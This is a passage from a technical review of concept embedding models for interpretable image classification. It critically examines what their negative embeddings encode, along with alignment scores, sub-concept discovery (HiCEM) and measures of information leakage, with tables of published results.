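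Every number in a CEM's bottleneck belongs to a named concept, but the concept labels act on each negative embedding only along the direction v. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore overstate the labels' role when they argue that all information in a CEM flows through concepts because the labels supervise the whole embedding, unlike the free units of a Hybrid CBM. Parisini and colleagues similarly note that an "arbitrary amount of information" can pass through the vectors as long as these still predict the concept.

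### What ties each vector to its role

The mixture formula determines when the label predictor receives each vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected this to produce two separate, meaningful sets of representations, but a vector that the model uses whenever white wings are absent does not necessarily describe their absence.

The vector for a concept's absence need not differ from the vector for its presence. Suppose both were (−0.2, 1) for a photograph of a bird without white wings. With the earlier scoring weights, (0.5, 0.4) and (2, −3), the score would be −3.1 and the concept probability about 0.04, which is a good prediction. But the mixture would be (−0.2, 1) and the contribution −1.2 at every value of p. If the two vectors matched in every photograph, the model could still predict concepts and species accurately, but correcting the white-wings prediction would have no effect.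 The same is true if the vectors differ only in directions to which the label predictor gives no weight. Accurate concept predictions therefore don't show that the vectors have their intended meanings.

RandInt is meant to tie the vectors more firmly to their roles, but it still allows c⁺ and c⁻ to be identical, in which case replacing p with the true label leaves the mixture unchanged. RandInt favours different vectors when the true label helps identify the species by adding information that the model has not already extracted from the photograph. Wrong concept predictions create such cases, but these errors may become rare on training photographs that the model has learned well.

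Espinosa Zarlenga suggests another reason why the roles might settle. When training includes corrections, the part of the representation that a correction changes already contains the true concept value. Using that value should be simpler than learning to encode it elsewhere, and neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions. He tested the idea on an ordinary bird classifier. During training, he treated 22 of its neurons as concept scores and added a loss on the species predicted after setting them to the true concept values. Without a concept loss, the neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an independently trained CBM on the same concepts.

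This is good evidence that how a model uses a component can shape what the component contains, but it applies only partly to a CEM. Setting a neuron to 0 or 1 inserts the concept's value itself, while correcting a concept in a CEM selects a vector that can contain almost anything. Parisini and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the two embeddings may encode the concept's state only weakly.

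### Conditions for representing absence

To represent absence in its own right, a model should do more than give a vector the right name. It should meet four conditions: the negative embedding has content of its own, the model uses that embedding, the embedding is separable from the representation of presence, and "unknown" has a different state.

A negative embedding has content of its own if it holds information about how or why its concept is absent. For white wings, that could be that the wings are grey or brown. The negative embedding in the XOR example doesn't qualify, because it varies only with the other concept. Information that only identifies the species doesn't count either, since any unlabelled unit could hold it.

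The model must also use absence when it predicts the label. Changing a concept from present to absent should alter the species totals in a sensible direction, but if the two vectors were identical, the change would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to corrections as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. He also stresses that a well-organised representation cannot guarantee correct use, which depends on the label predictor too. An ordinary CBM can pass this test with a single score, so passing it does not show that the second vector was needed.

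Separability from presence means that c⁻ should indicate absence without a comparison with c⁺. Scoring the two vectors separately requires this, but the joint scoring function doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a related condition, localization, which requires the part that a correction changes to contain what a concept's value adds to the label prediction. When the mixture is written as c⁻ + p(c⁺ − c⁻), that part is p(c⁺ − c⁻), and c⁻ is what remains when p is 0. On this reading, c⁻ is a background for the concept and not a representation of its absence. But the mixture can equally be written as c⁺ + (1 − p)(c⁻ − c⁺), which makes c⁺ the background, so the formula doesn't determine which vector has that role.

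Finally, to represent "unknown", the model needs a state that the label predictor can distinguish from "absent". In the earlier example, a probability of 0.5 gives the mixture (0.9, 0.75). For another photograph, the negative embedding might be (0.9, 0.75), with a probability of 0. The label predictor would then receive the same two numbers for a bird whose wings are hidden and for one whose wings are clearly not white.

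## What the learned negative embeddings contain

A trained negative embedding could record what a bird has in place of white wings, or it could identify the species. Researchers have examined trained CEMs with plots, probes and autoencoders, but nearly always through the mixture ĉ rather than c⁻ alone. When p is close to 0, however, ĉ is almost entirely c⁻, so for birds that lack a concept, ĉ shows roughly what the concept's negative embedding contains.

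### Clusters, neighbours and probes

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the "has white wings" mixtures of test photographs with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Birds with white wings formed one clear cluster and birds without them another. For a Hybrid CBM, they plotted all the unlabelled units together. The two groups were harder to separate in that plot, and adding the concept's own score to the units did not help much. The models differed in the same way on three more concepts picked at random.

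The mixing step would tend to produce two clusters anyway, because when p is close to 0 or 1, the mixed embedding is almost entirely one of the two vectors. The plot could still show two clusters even if the two vectors were identical for each bird, because the model computes p from the pair, so the pair has to differ between birds with and without white wings.

Both large clusters in the plot contained subclusters. The five nearest neighbours of some random test birds matched them on the concept and tended to be the same type of bird. The researchers suggest that the embeddings are arranged first by concept and then by species. The negative embeddings of birds without white wings would then carry a good deal of information about species. This is expected from the gradients, since the concept labels push each negative embedding along only one of its 16 dimensions.

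One experiment tested whether the bottleneck also held concepts that were not labelled during training. A CEM and a Hybrid CBM were trained on 28 randomly chosen bird concepts, and a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a finished representation without changing it, was then fitted for each of the other 84. The probes averaged 94.33% accuracy on the CEM's bottleneck and 91.83% on the Hybrid CBM's. The two bottlenecks were the same size, and the models were about equally good at naming species and predicting the 28 concepts, so the difference probably reflects how the models arrange their information.

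The 94.33% is harder to interpret. A probe that always answered "absent" would score around 90% across the full set of concepts. The majority vote also gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a bottleneck that identified the species perfectly could predict all 84 concepts without representing wings or beaks. And because the probes read the whole bottleneck, their accuracy doesn't show what the negative embeddings in particular contain.

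### The concept alignment score

A vector has no accuracy of its own, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score to measure how well a representation matches its concept. For one concept, they group the test examples into clusters by their representations and check whether the examples in each cluster share the same concept label. The measure of agreement is called homogeneity:

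homogeneity = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C)

H(C) is the entropy of the concept labels, which is the uncertainty about whether a random example has the concept. H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the example's cluster is known. Suppose ten of 100 birds have white wings, so H(C) is 0.47 bits. If one cluster holds those ten and ten others, and a second holds the remaining 80, only the first leaves any uncertainty. H(C | Π) is then 0.2 bits and the homogeneity is 0.57. The alignment score averages homogeneity over all the concepts and over cluster counts from two to the number of test examples, in steps of 50.

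The scores below are percentages. In "Hidden numbers", a synthetic task, the concepts are the signs of three random numbers. In "Dot", the concepts are whether each of two hidden arrows points the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label is whether the two hidden arrows point the same way as each other.

| Task | No concept training | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
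| XOR | 79.65 | 99.86 | 99.92 | 98.53 | 98.79 |
| Hidden numbers | 63.02 | 85.80 | 97.84 | 73.75 | 97.55 |
| Dot | 57.31 | 93.40 | 87.86 | 72.66 | 95.98 |
| Birds (CUB) | 82.12 | 81.18 | 80.79 | 83.19 | 86.14 |
| Faces | 71.66 | 74.48 | 75.56 | 77.48 | 79.47 |

The CEM did well on every task and came first on Dot and both image tasks. But on the bird dataset, a network that never saw a concept label scored 82.12, slightly above both scalar CBMs. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, this network should have scored well below the CBMs, because the score is meant to measure how faithfully a representation follows its concept labels.

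Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the result to how concepts are distributed across species. Many bird concepts occur in only a few species, so clusters of the same species also group birds with the same concepts. Averaging over clusterings strengthens this effect because, with thousands of test photographs and only 200 species, nearly all the clusterings have more clusters than there are species. Small clusters that each contain a single species are then enough for a high score.

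The paper also says that the same network scored lower on the faces because the concepts there are balanced across classes. But the face classes are defined by combinations of attributes that include all six concepts, so perfect clustering by class would sort the concepts perfectly too. A simpler reason for the lower score may be that the network put only about 27% of the faces in the right class, which leaves its clusters badly mixed.

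The CEM scored 86.14 on the bird dataset, clearly above the 82.12 of the network trained only on species labels, but it also identified species more accurately. The score can't show how much of the difference comes from information about concepts, such as white wings, and how much comes from information about the kind of bird, such as a gull.

### Splitting a concept into sub-concepts

If the embeddings contain subclusters, some of these might correspond to finer concepts that people would recognise. Hill and colleagues developed Concept Splitting to find them. They run a CEM trained on broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables", on the training images and collect each concept's mixtures. They then separate the mixtures with p above 0.5 from the rest. They use the model's prediction p rather than the true label because p determines which embedding dominates the mixture.

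Each group gets its own sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it strongly enough get the label 1. Features from the first group are positive sub-concepts, such as "contains onions". Features from the second group are negative sub-concepts, which can be active only when the parent concept is absent.

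A negative sub-concept is active only when its parent concept is absent, partly because the method labels every image outside the "absent" group 0, whatever the image shows. The method does not require a negative sub-concept to be a way of lacking the parent. For example, if the autoencoder found a feature for hooked beaks among birds without white wings, "hooked beak" would become a negative sub-concept of white wings, and white-winged birds with hooked beaks would be labelled 0.

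The sparsity is also a weak constraint. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 12,288 features and uses 32 of them on average to rebuild an embedding of only 16 numbers. Sixteen suitable features would be enough to rebuild any such embedding exactly, so an autoencoder can do this well even if its features are not meaningful. Hill and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to find meaningful concepts.

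They then train a new model, the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), on the broad concepts and the discovered sub-concepts together. It starts with a preliminary pair of vectors for each broad concept. From the preliminary negative vector, one small layer per negative sub-concept computes that sub-concept's own embedding, and a shared scoring function turns each embedding into a probability. The final negative embedding is the weighted sum

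c⁻ = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where the terms run over the negative sub-concepts. The positive side works in the same way, and a side without sub-concepts keeps its preliminary vector.

In a dataset of handwritten digits from 0 to 6, the absence of the concept "the first digit is greater than 3" can mean that the first digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the model gives 2 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, the negative embedding is 0.9 times the vector for 2 plus 0.1 times the vector for 3. A reader can then interpret the absence of the broad concept in terms of what is there instead. But each sub-concept has only one vector, so the model represents the absence of a 2 by multiplying its vector by zero, as in an ordinary CBM.

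### How well the sub-concepts match human ones

To check the discovered sub-concepts, Hill and colleagues withheld a "bank" of finer concepts from the first CEM. They matched each bank concept to the discovered sub-concept that predicted it best, if the AUC was above 0.7. They left unmatched sub-concepts out of both the evaluation and the HiCEM. The results therefore describe only the sub-concepts that matched a human concept, and the paper doesn't report how many went unmatched.

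They used five datasets with such banks:

- **MNIST-ADD** shows two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The broad concepts are whether each digit is greater than 3.
- **SHAPES** shows a coloured shape on a coloured background, with broad concepts such as "the shape is a polygon".
- **CUB** has a light-colour and a dark-colour concept for each part of the bird, with the exact colours held back.
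- **AwA2** has photographs of 50 kinds of animal. "Patterned", for example, merges patches, spots and stripes.
- **PseudoKitchens** is their own set of 12,000 computer-rendered kitchens. The task is to name one of ten recipes from the ingredients on show, and broad concepts such as "contains fruit" stand in for apples, pears and so on. The renderer records exactly where each visible ingredient is, so the labels can tell a hidden apple from one in view.

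ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Its 55 broad concepts came from a dictionary hierarchy, and there was no bank. The control in the table below is a HiCEM of the same shape that gets no sub-concept labels.

| Dataset | Sub-concept AUC, HiCEM | Sub-concept AUC, control | Broad-concept AUC, CEM / HiCEM | Task accuracy, CEM / HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 92% / 92% |
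| SHAPES | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 89% / 87% |
| CUB | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 76% / 74% |
| AwA2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 98% / 98% |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 66% / 65% |
| ImageNet | – | – | 1.00 / 0.99 | 79% / 78% |

The discovered labels clearly help, especially on the animal and kitchen datasets, and they reduce accuracy little elsewhere. The hierarchical structure contributes less, since an ordinary CEM trained on both the broad concepts and the discovered sub-concepts predicted the sub-concepts just as well. Correcting sub-concepts usually raised task accuracy, though some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On CUB and PseudoKitchens, the gain was larger in the HiCEM than in that CEM.

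The researchers also replaced the autoencoders with a clustering algorithm, again run separately on present and absent cases. This raised the sub-concept AUC on the birds from 0.85 to 0.90 and changed the digit, shape and kitchen results by at most 0.02. When the researchers wrote the true digits directly into the embeddings, Concept Splitting recovered the digits with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC of 0.93 for ordinary embeddings may therefore be due more to what the CEM stored than to a weakness in the search.

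The source of the stored information is less clear. All these models start from CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions, which very likely distinguishes apples from pears before any CEM training. The baselines don't include autoencoders trained on CLIP's representation, so the experiments can't show whether the CEM organised the sub-concepts or only preserved distinctions already present in that representation.

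### Positive and negative sub-concepts compared

Hill and colleagues do not report how many negative sub-concepts they found, or give separate accuracy or interpretability figures for them. The AUCs of 0.88 on AwA2 and PseudoKitchens must describe positive sub-concepts only, because every concept in the bank for these datasets is a special case of its parent, as apples are of fruit. A negative sub-concept of "contains fruit" has the label 0 whenever the model predicts fruit, so its AUC for "contains apples" would be below 0.5 and could never pass the threshold of 0.7. The HiCEMs trained on these two datasets therefore had no negative sub-concepts.

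The digits are a better test. The bank has 14 concepts, one for each of the seven possible values of two digits. Eight of them (a 0, 1, 2 or 3 in either position) can occur only when the parent is absent. If all 14 found a match, the eight negative ones must have averaged at least 0.88, because the overall mean was 0.93 and the six positive ones cannot exceed 1. But the paper doesn't report which ones matched, and its illustrated example, "the top digit is 6", is positive. For the birds, a dark colour could be a positive sub-concept of "dark" or a negative one of "light", and the published description doesn't say which parent the researchers assigned it to.

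The user study on ImageNet doesn't fill the gap. Hill and colleagues named each discovered sub-concept automatically, using CLIP to pick the best of 20,000 common English words. Twenty volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, then answered up to 100 questions each. In each question, they judged either whether the sub-concept is an example of its parent or whether an image shows the sub-concept. The controls used random words and random images.

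| Question | Yes | No | Not sure | Same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example of parent? Discovered name | 241 (60.6%) | 109 (27.4%) | 19 (4.8%) | 29 (7.3%) |
| Example of parent? Random word | 16 (3.8%) | 387 (91.3%) | 20 (4.7%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Image shows it? Labelled image | 244 (54.8%) | 172 (38.7%) | 29 (6.5%) | – |
| Image shows it? Random image | 4 (0.9%) | 424 (97.9%) | 5 (1.2%) | – |

Both differences from the controls are statistically significant, but random words and images are a weak baseline. Hill and colleagues report 67.9% agreement on the first question by counting "same thing" as well as "yes", although a sub-concept that means the same as its parent doesn't divide the parent concept. On the second question, participants rejected almost four in ten of the labelled images. Errors in either the labels or the automatic names could explain this.

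The first question also makes sense only for positive sub-concepts. If "dog" were a negative sub-concept of "vehicle", the right answer to "Is dog an example of vehicle?" would be no, and the study would count a valid negative sub-concept as a failure.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), a follow-up, extends the method to further levels. It uses a hierarchical autoencoder that attaches a second, smaller dictionary to each feature, so that "contains fruit" can split into "apple" and then into "red apple". Its new model, the Deep-HiCEM, gives sub-concepts their own pairs of positive and negative embeddings, which removes the return to zero at the lower level. But the model also goes back to scoring the two preliminary vectors jointly, so the negative vector no longer has to indicate absence by itself.

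Hill and colleagues tested it on the digits, shapes, birds and animals, and replaced the original kitchens with PseudoKitchens-2, which distinguishes five variants of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. On PseudoKitchens-2, the mean AUC was 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for the variants. On the other datasets, the sub-concept AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, within 0.03 of the two-level model's, and task accuracy was at most one percentage point lower than that model's. Correcting discovered concepts sometimes reduced task accuracy, most noticeably on PseudoKitchens-2, and the researchers suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. They again give no separate results for negative sub-concepts, and the kitchen variants are all positive.

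### Comparing vectors

If the vectors reflected meaning, related concepts should have similar vectors. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. They got one vector per concept from a CEM by averaging the concept's mixtures over the training examples in which it was present. That average is essentially the positive embedding, so their study doesn't cover the negative embeddings.

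The simplest dataset tested pairs each handwritten digit with its own colour, so "digit 2" and "colour 2" always occur together. For 87% of concepts in the CEM, the most similar vector was the partner's, though this figure varied widely between runs. Three other concept representations, including a plain list of which examples have the concept, matched every concept to its partner.

On the bird data, each concept's three most similar concepts had an overlap of 0.03 between two training runs of the same CEM, and 0.02 after slight changes to the data. Two random choices of three from the other 111 concepts would overlap by 3/111, or about 0.03, so the similarities were no more repeatable than chance. The most similar concepts' overlap with those that had similar effects on the species prediction was 0.06, compared with 0.73 for the plain lists. The CEM did better on chest x-rays with 13 concepts,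 at 0.41 to 0.50 on the same three measures, where chance would give 0.25.

This is probably because each concept has its own generating layers and its own weights in the label predictor, so training does not require an entry in one concept's embedding to mean the same as that entry in another's. The concepts share only the scoring function. The result shows that distances between concepts are a poor guide to meaning, but the model may still use the relations between them. Raman and colleagues also found that CEMs predicted concepts and labels more accurately as the link between digit and colour grew stronger.

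Neither they nor Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nor Hill and colleagues report the angle or distance between a concept's two embeddings. Either measurement would need careful interpretation, because both can change without affecting the model's predictions. In the earlier worked example, c⁺ = (2, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−0.2, 1) are 87° apart. Adding (10.4, 10) to both leaves the concept's score unchanged and raises the species' total by 0.4 at every value of p, which the species' bias can offset. The predictions stay the same, but the angle falls to about 7°. This shift doesn't change the distance, but halving both vectors and doubling the weights applied to them would halve it without changing any prediction. It would be more useful to measure how much the species totals change when c⁺ replaces c⁻.

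### One absence or many

The digit task gives fairly direct evidence that negative embeddings can hold content of their own. In about a third of digit pairs (16 of 49, if all digits are equally common), neither digit is greater than 3, so both concepts are absent and the label predictor receives almost only negative embeddings. If these embeddings recorded only that the digits were small, the best guess for the sum would be 3, which is right a quarter of the time. The CEM's overall accuracy was 92%, so even if all its errors fell on these pairs, it would still have been right on about three quarters of them. The negative embeddings must therefore contain a good deal of information about which small digits are present.

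The concept "greater than 3" is absent for four different digits, 0 to 3, and the task forces the model to tell them apart. The digit's value also describes how the concept is absent, because being a 2 is one way of not being greater than 3. The value is not equivalent to the task label, since a sum of 3 can come from 0 and 3 or from 1 and 2.

A bird without white wings has grey, brown or black ones instead, so the negative embedding for white wings could record which colour the bird has. Clusters and probes can't show whether it does, because the majority vote in the bird data gives every bird of a species the same wing-colour labels. A negative embedding that records "grey instead of white" would give the same clusters and probe results as one that records only the species. The full set of 112 concepts also includes other wing colours, so the label predictor can learn about grey wings from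 another concept's positive embedding.

A kitchen without fruit need not contain anything in its place. It may hold the ingredients for risotto or for hot chocolate, and a negative embedding that distinguishes these describes the rest of the kitchen more than the lack of fruit. When a HiCEM has negative sub-concepts, it uses the most likely one to estimate the probability that the concept is absent. This works for digits, where something else must take the missing digit's place, but it fits fruit poorly because no particular object indicates that fruit is missing.

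## Task accuracy and information leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the CEM to stay accurate when the named concepts don't include all the information the task needs. It does, but the Hybrid CBM also stays accurate in most of their tests. Much of the accuracy seems to come from leakage, meaning information in a concept's representation that the true concept value doesn't provide. Researchers disagree about whether leakage makes the model less interpretable.

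### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Besides XOR, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the models on two other synthetic tasks and on photographs of birds and faces. In the Trigonometry task, the label is whether the first two hidden numbers add up to more than zero. The inputs include h + sin(h) for each hidden number h. This quantity always increases with h, so a network can in principle recover the numbers and compute the label. In the Dot task, the inputs are the sum and the difference of two random arrows, and the label is whether the arrows are less than 90° apart. This is true exactly when the sum is longer than the difference, so these inputs also determine the label.

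Unlike the 112 bird concepts, which are enough to determine the species, the face concepts don't determine the class. The researchers took the eight most evenly split of 40 yes/no attributes, made each of the 256 possible combinations a class, and gave the models only six of those eight attributes as concepts. They also kept one image in twelve and shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which probably contributed to the low accuracy.

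The table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs, in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Hidden numbers | Dot | Birds (CUB) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept training | 98.47 | 97.57 (97.01–98.09) | 73.41 (71.83–74.70) | 26.80 (25.90–27.84) |
| Boolean CBM | 77.77 (77.52–77.99) | 48.00 | 67.11 (65.29–68.56) | 24.23 |
| Fuzzy CBM | 98.37 | 48.17 (48.02–48.31) | 72.98 (70.39–76.30) | 25.07 (24.36–25.81) |
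| Hybrid CBM | 98.67 (98.42–98.90) | 96.67 | 70.70 (64.28–77.68) | 30.24 (29.13–31.41) |
| CEM | 98.43 (97.79–99.01) | 97.13 | 77.11 (75.89–78.10) | 30.63 (29.62–31.74) |

The table omits intervals that were published with zero width, which are best treated as missing. Zero width would mean that all five runs had the same accuracy, but that can't always be true. The Dot test set has 600 points, so a single run could score 97.00% or 97.17%, but not the reported 97.13%.

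The scalar CBMs did no better than guessing on Dot, and the CEM beat the Boolean CBM by 49 points. This gap reflects both missing information in the concepts and a label predictor that is too simple. The concepts show which side of a fixed line each arrow lies on. Two arrows on the same side point the same way three times in four, and two on opposite sides only once in four. A predictor given the true concept values could therefore reach 75% accuracy by checking whether the sides match, but a linear predictor can't do this, as in the XOR task.

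On the birds, the CEM was clearly more accurate than the network without concept training, but its interval slightly overlaps the Fuzzy CBM's and lies mostly inside the Hybrid CBM's very wide one. This overlap doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, but five runs of each are too few to tell which is better. On the faces, the CEM and the Hybrid CBM are almost equally accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the CEM's advantage on the faces over the network without concept training as "+5%", but their table shows 3.8 percentage points. The Hybrid CBM beat the same network by 3.4 points, and those two differ only in that the network is not trained on the concept labels. Most of the CEM's gain on the faces therefore probably comes from training on concept labels at all, which makes sense because six of the eight attributes that define the class are concepts.

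More recent papers mostly use the CEM as a baseline. Parisini and colleagues describe it as more accurate than ordinary CBMs and often as accurate as networks without concepts. Hill and colleagues' hierarchical model from 2026 matched an ordinary CEM or came within two points of it.

### The information-plane explanation

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explained their accuracy results with the information plane, which plots two mutual informations over the course of training. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One axis shows I(X; Ĉ), how much information the bottleneck Ĉ retains about the input X, and the other shows I(Ĉ; Y), how much information Ĉ provides about the label Y.

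The researchers expected a scalar bottleneck to discard input information when trained on both the concept and label losses, and a wider one to keep it. The mutual information I(X; Ĉ) rose throughout training in the CEM and the Hybrid CBM, but tended to fall after a while in the Boolean and Fuzzy CBMs. The researchers concluded that embeddings avoid a trade-off between predicting the concepts and predicting the label.

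One difficulty is that the estimate of I(X; Ĉ) depends on the scale of the activations. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so with continuous activations I(X; Ĉ) has no finite value unless one adds noise. The researchers added random noise whose variance was the number of bottleneck units divided by 100, which for the bird models is 1.12 for a scalar CBM and 17.92 for the CEM. The estimate then depends on how far apart the photographs lie in the bottleneck relative to the noise. If training doubled every embedding and halved all the weights applied to it, the predictions would stay the same but the estimate would rise. Probabilities can't grow much in this way because they lie between 0 and 1. Part of the steady rise in the CEM's estimate could therefore come from larger activations rather than more information.

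The other difficulty is that the network without concept training also lost input information, yet it was about as accurate as the CEM on the synthetic tasks. A network can discard much of its input and still keep the information that determines the label. The plots are therefore consistent with the researchers' explanation, but they don't show that compression made the scalar models less accurate.

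Removing concepts indicates more directly where the accuracy comes from. With only 28 of the bird concepts, a CEM reached 76.76%, almost the same as its 77.11% with all 112, and a Hybrid CBM reached 77.15%. Parisini and colleagues point out that accuracy stays about the same even without 90% of the concepts. This alone doesn't prove that the concepts are unimportant, because when they gave a small network the true values of just 22 bird concepts, it put 83.6% of the birds in the right species. But the Boolean and Fuzzy CBMs, trained on the same reduced sets of labels, lost much more accuracy than the CEM. The CEM must therefore be getting information about species from somewhere other than the concept values.

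### Measuring leakage in scalar models

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the label. For example, a score for white wings has this leakage if it contains more information about the species than the true answer to "does it have white wings?" does. Interconcept leakage is extra information about other concepts, for example if the white-wings score contains more information about the beak than the true wing colour does.

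For concept i, with cᵢ the true value, ĉᵢ the predicted score, y the label and H the entropy, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

For example, in their toy task, the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. The label then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits of that uncertainty, or 38%. If training turned the first concept's score into a copy of the label, knowing the score would remove 100%, and its CTL would be 0.62.

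The interconcept score compares two predicted concepts in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The researchers average CTL over the concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts. They count one model as leakier than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

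Setting negative values to zero has a drawback. An encoder that predicts a concept badly loses some of the information that the concept's true value has about the label. If it leaks about as much information as it loses, CTL is near zero despite the leakage. The scores are therefore most reliable for models that predict their concepts well.

Both scores require estimates of mutual information, which the researchers compute with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger nearest-neighbour method. For each example, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts the examples within that distance on each variable alone. Lower counts indicate that the variables depend more strongly on each other.

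To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues used a measure of leakage that doesn't rely on information theory. They took the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concept values and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those values. A large difference means that the model's predictor relies on something other than the concepts. Two CBMs trained on pictures of coloured solids both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly, so ordinary accuracy figures didn't distinguish them. When given the true concept values, one was as accurate as the predictor trained on them, while the other was 67 points less accurate.

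They then trained scalar CBMs with different concept-loss weights on eight datasets, six of them synthetic, and measured how this shortfall correlated with CTL, ICL and an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS). The OIS comes from training small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' representations.

| Measure | Correlation on birds | Correlation on skin lesions | Range over eight datasets | Datasets with p < 0.05 |
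|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 |
| ICL | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 |
| OIS | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 |

CTL is a useful predictor, though its correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. CTL beat the OIS on every dataset, but ICL was slightly behind the OIS on three, although the researchers write that both of their scores beat it on all of them. In CBMs trained independently on rounded concept values, which cannot leak, CTL and ICL were close to zero, as they should be, while the OIS was not.

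The scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss increased, but it never disappeared, and very high weights often made training fail. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making the label depend on the concepts in a way a linear predictor couldn't represent increased it in 7 of 9. Logits leaked more than probabilities, which suggests that models use spare capacity when they have it, and a 16-number vector for a yes/no concept has far more spare capacity than a logit.

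### Leakage in the embeddings

CTL and ICL can't be applied directly to a CEM's mixtures. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes/no concept label from the estimate for a 16-number vector would mix the bias with the leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction. They measured the share of the uncertainty about the task label that each mixture removes, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y), and averaged it over the concepts. They calculated the same averages for each mixture's own concept and for the other concepts.

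Without the subtraction, no single value shows how much a CEM leaks, but the measures can still be compared between CEMs with embeddings of the same length. CEMs whose mixtures revealed more about the label had higher task accuracy. Concept accuracy was related neither to task accuracy nor to the amount of label information in the mixtures. The mixtures also clustered by label when the researchers plotted them. Since the concept loss only requires p to be correct, the researchers conclude that CEMs depend heavily on concepts-task leakage for their task accuracy, whatever the training settings.

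Their result for interconcept leakage is less expected. In an ordinary CBM, putting more weight on the concept loss reduces this leakage. In a CEM, a higher weight and more frequent RandInt made each mixture more informative about its own concept, as intended, but also about the other concepts. The researchers found no setting that increased a mixture's information about its own concept without also increasing its information about the others.

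If white wings and white tails usually go together, a vector that represents white wings better will also predict white tails better, even without leakage. The CEM measure does not subtract anything to correct for this. The problem matters most for the bird images and little for two of the synthetic image datasets, because the researchers built those with unrelated concepts.

They also calculated CTL and ICL for the CEM's concept probabilities alone. These scores fell as concept supervision got stronger, as in an ordinary CBM, while the vectors gained information about other concepts.

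### Alignment leakage

Training with random interventions can also produce what Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage, where aligned embeddings contain more information about the label than unaligned ones. An embedding is aligned if it matches the true value of the concept. For the concept "white wings", c⁺ is the aligned embedding for a gull with white wings, and c⁻ is the aligned embedding for a crow. A correct intervention always selects the aligned embedding.

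This happens because, when RandInt inserts the true value, only the aligned embedding gets a direct task gradient. The layer that generates c⁺ therefore learns mainly to tell white-winged species apart, and the layer that generates c⁻ learns to tell the others apart. Both layers still produce a vector for every bird, but a crow's c⁺ comes from a layer with little training on crows, so it may separate crows from cardinals poorly.

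RandInt is probably not the only cause. If the concept loss keeps p close to the true value, the aligned embedding gets nearly all of the direct gradient on ordinary training steps too. This fits the finding that alignment leakage was strongest when both the concept-loss weight and the RandInt probability were high.

The researchers measure the effect with the same share of label uncertainty as before. The score is the aligned value minus the unaligned value for c⁺, plus the same difference for c⁻, so it can range from −2 to 2. Suppose the shares were as follows (the numbers are invented):

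| Embedding | Birds with white wings | Birds without white wings |
|---|---|---|
| c⁺ | 0.5 (aligned) | 0.6 (unaligned) |
| c⁻ | 0.4 (unaligned) | 0.8 (aligned) |

The score is (0.5 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3. The first difference is negative, even though c⁺ is the more informative embedding for white-winged birds, because those birds belong to fewer species and there is less information about species for an embedding to carry. Adding the two differences removes this distortion, because the sum equals (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.6), where each difference compares the two embeddings on the same birds.

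Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on the bird dataset and one of three synthetic datasets, but not on the other two or the skin lesion dataset. Where it occurs, evidence from interventions is harder to interpret, because a correct intervention replaces a less informative vector with a more informative one. This can raise accuracy even if the label predictor makes no use of whether the wings are white.

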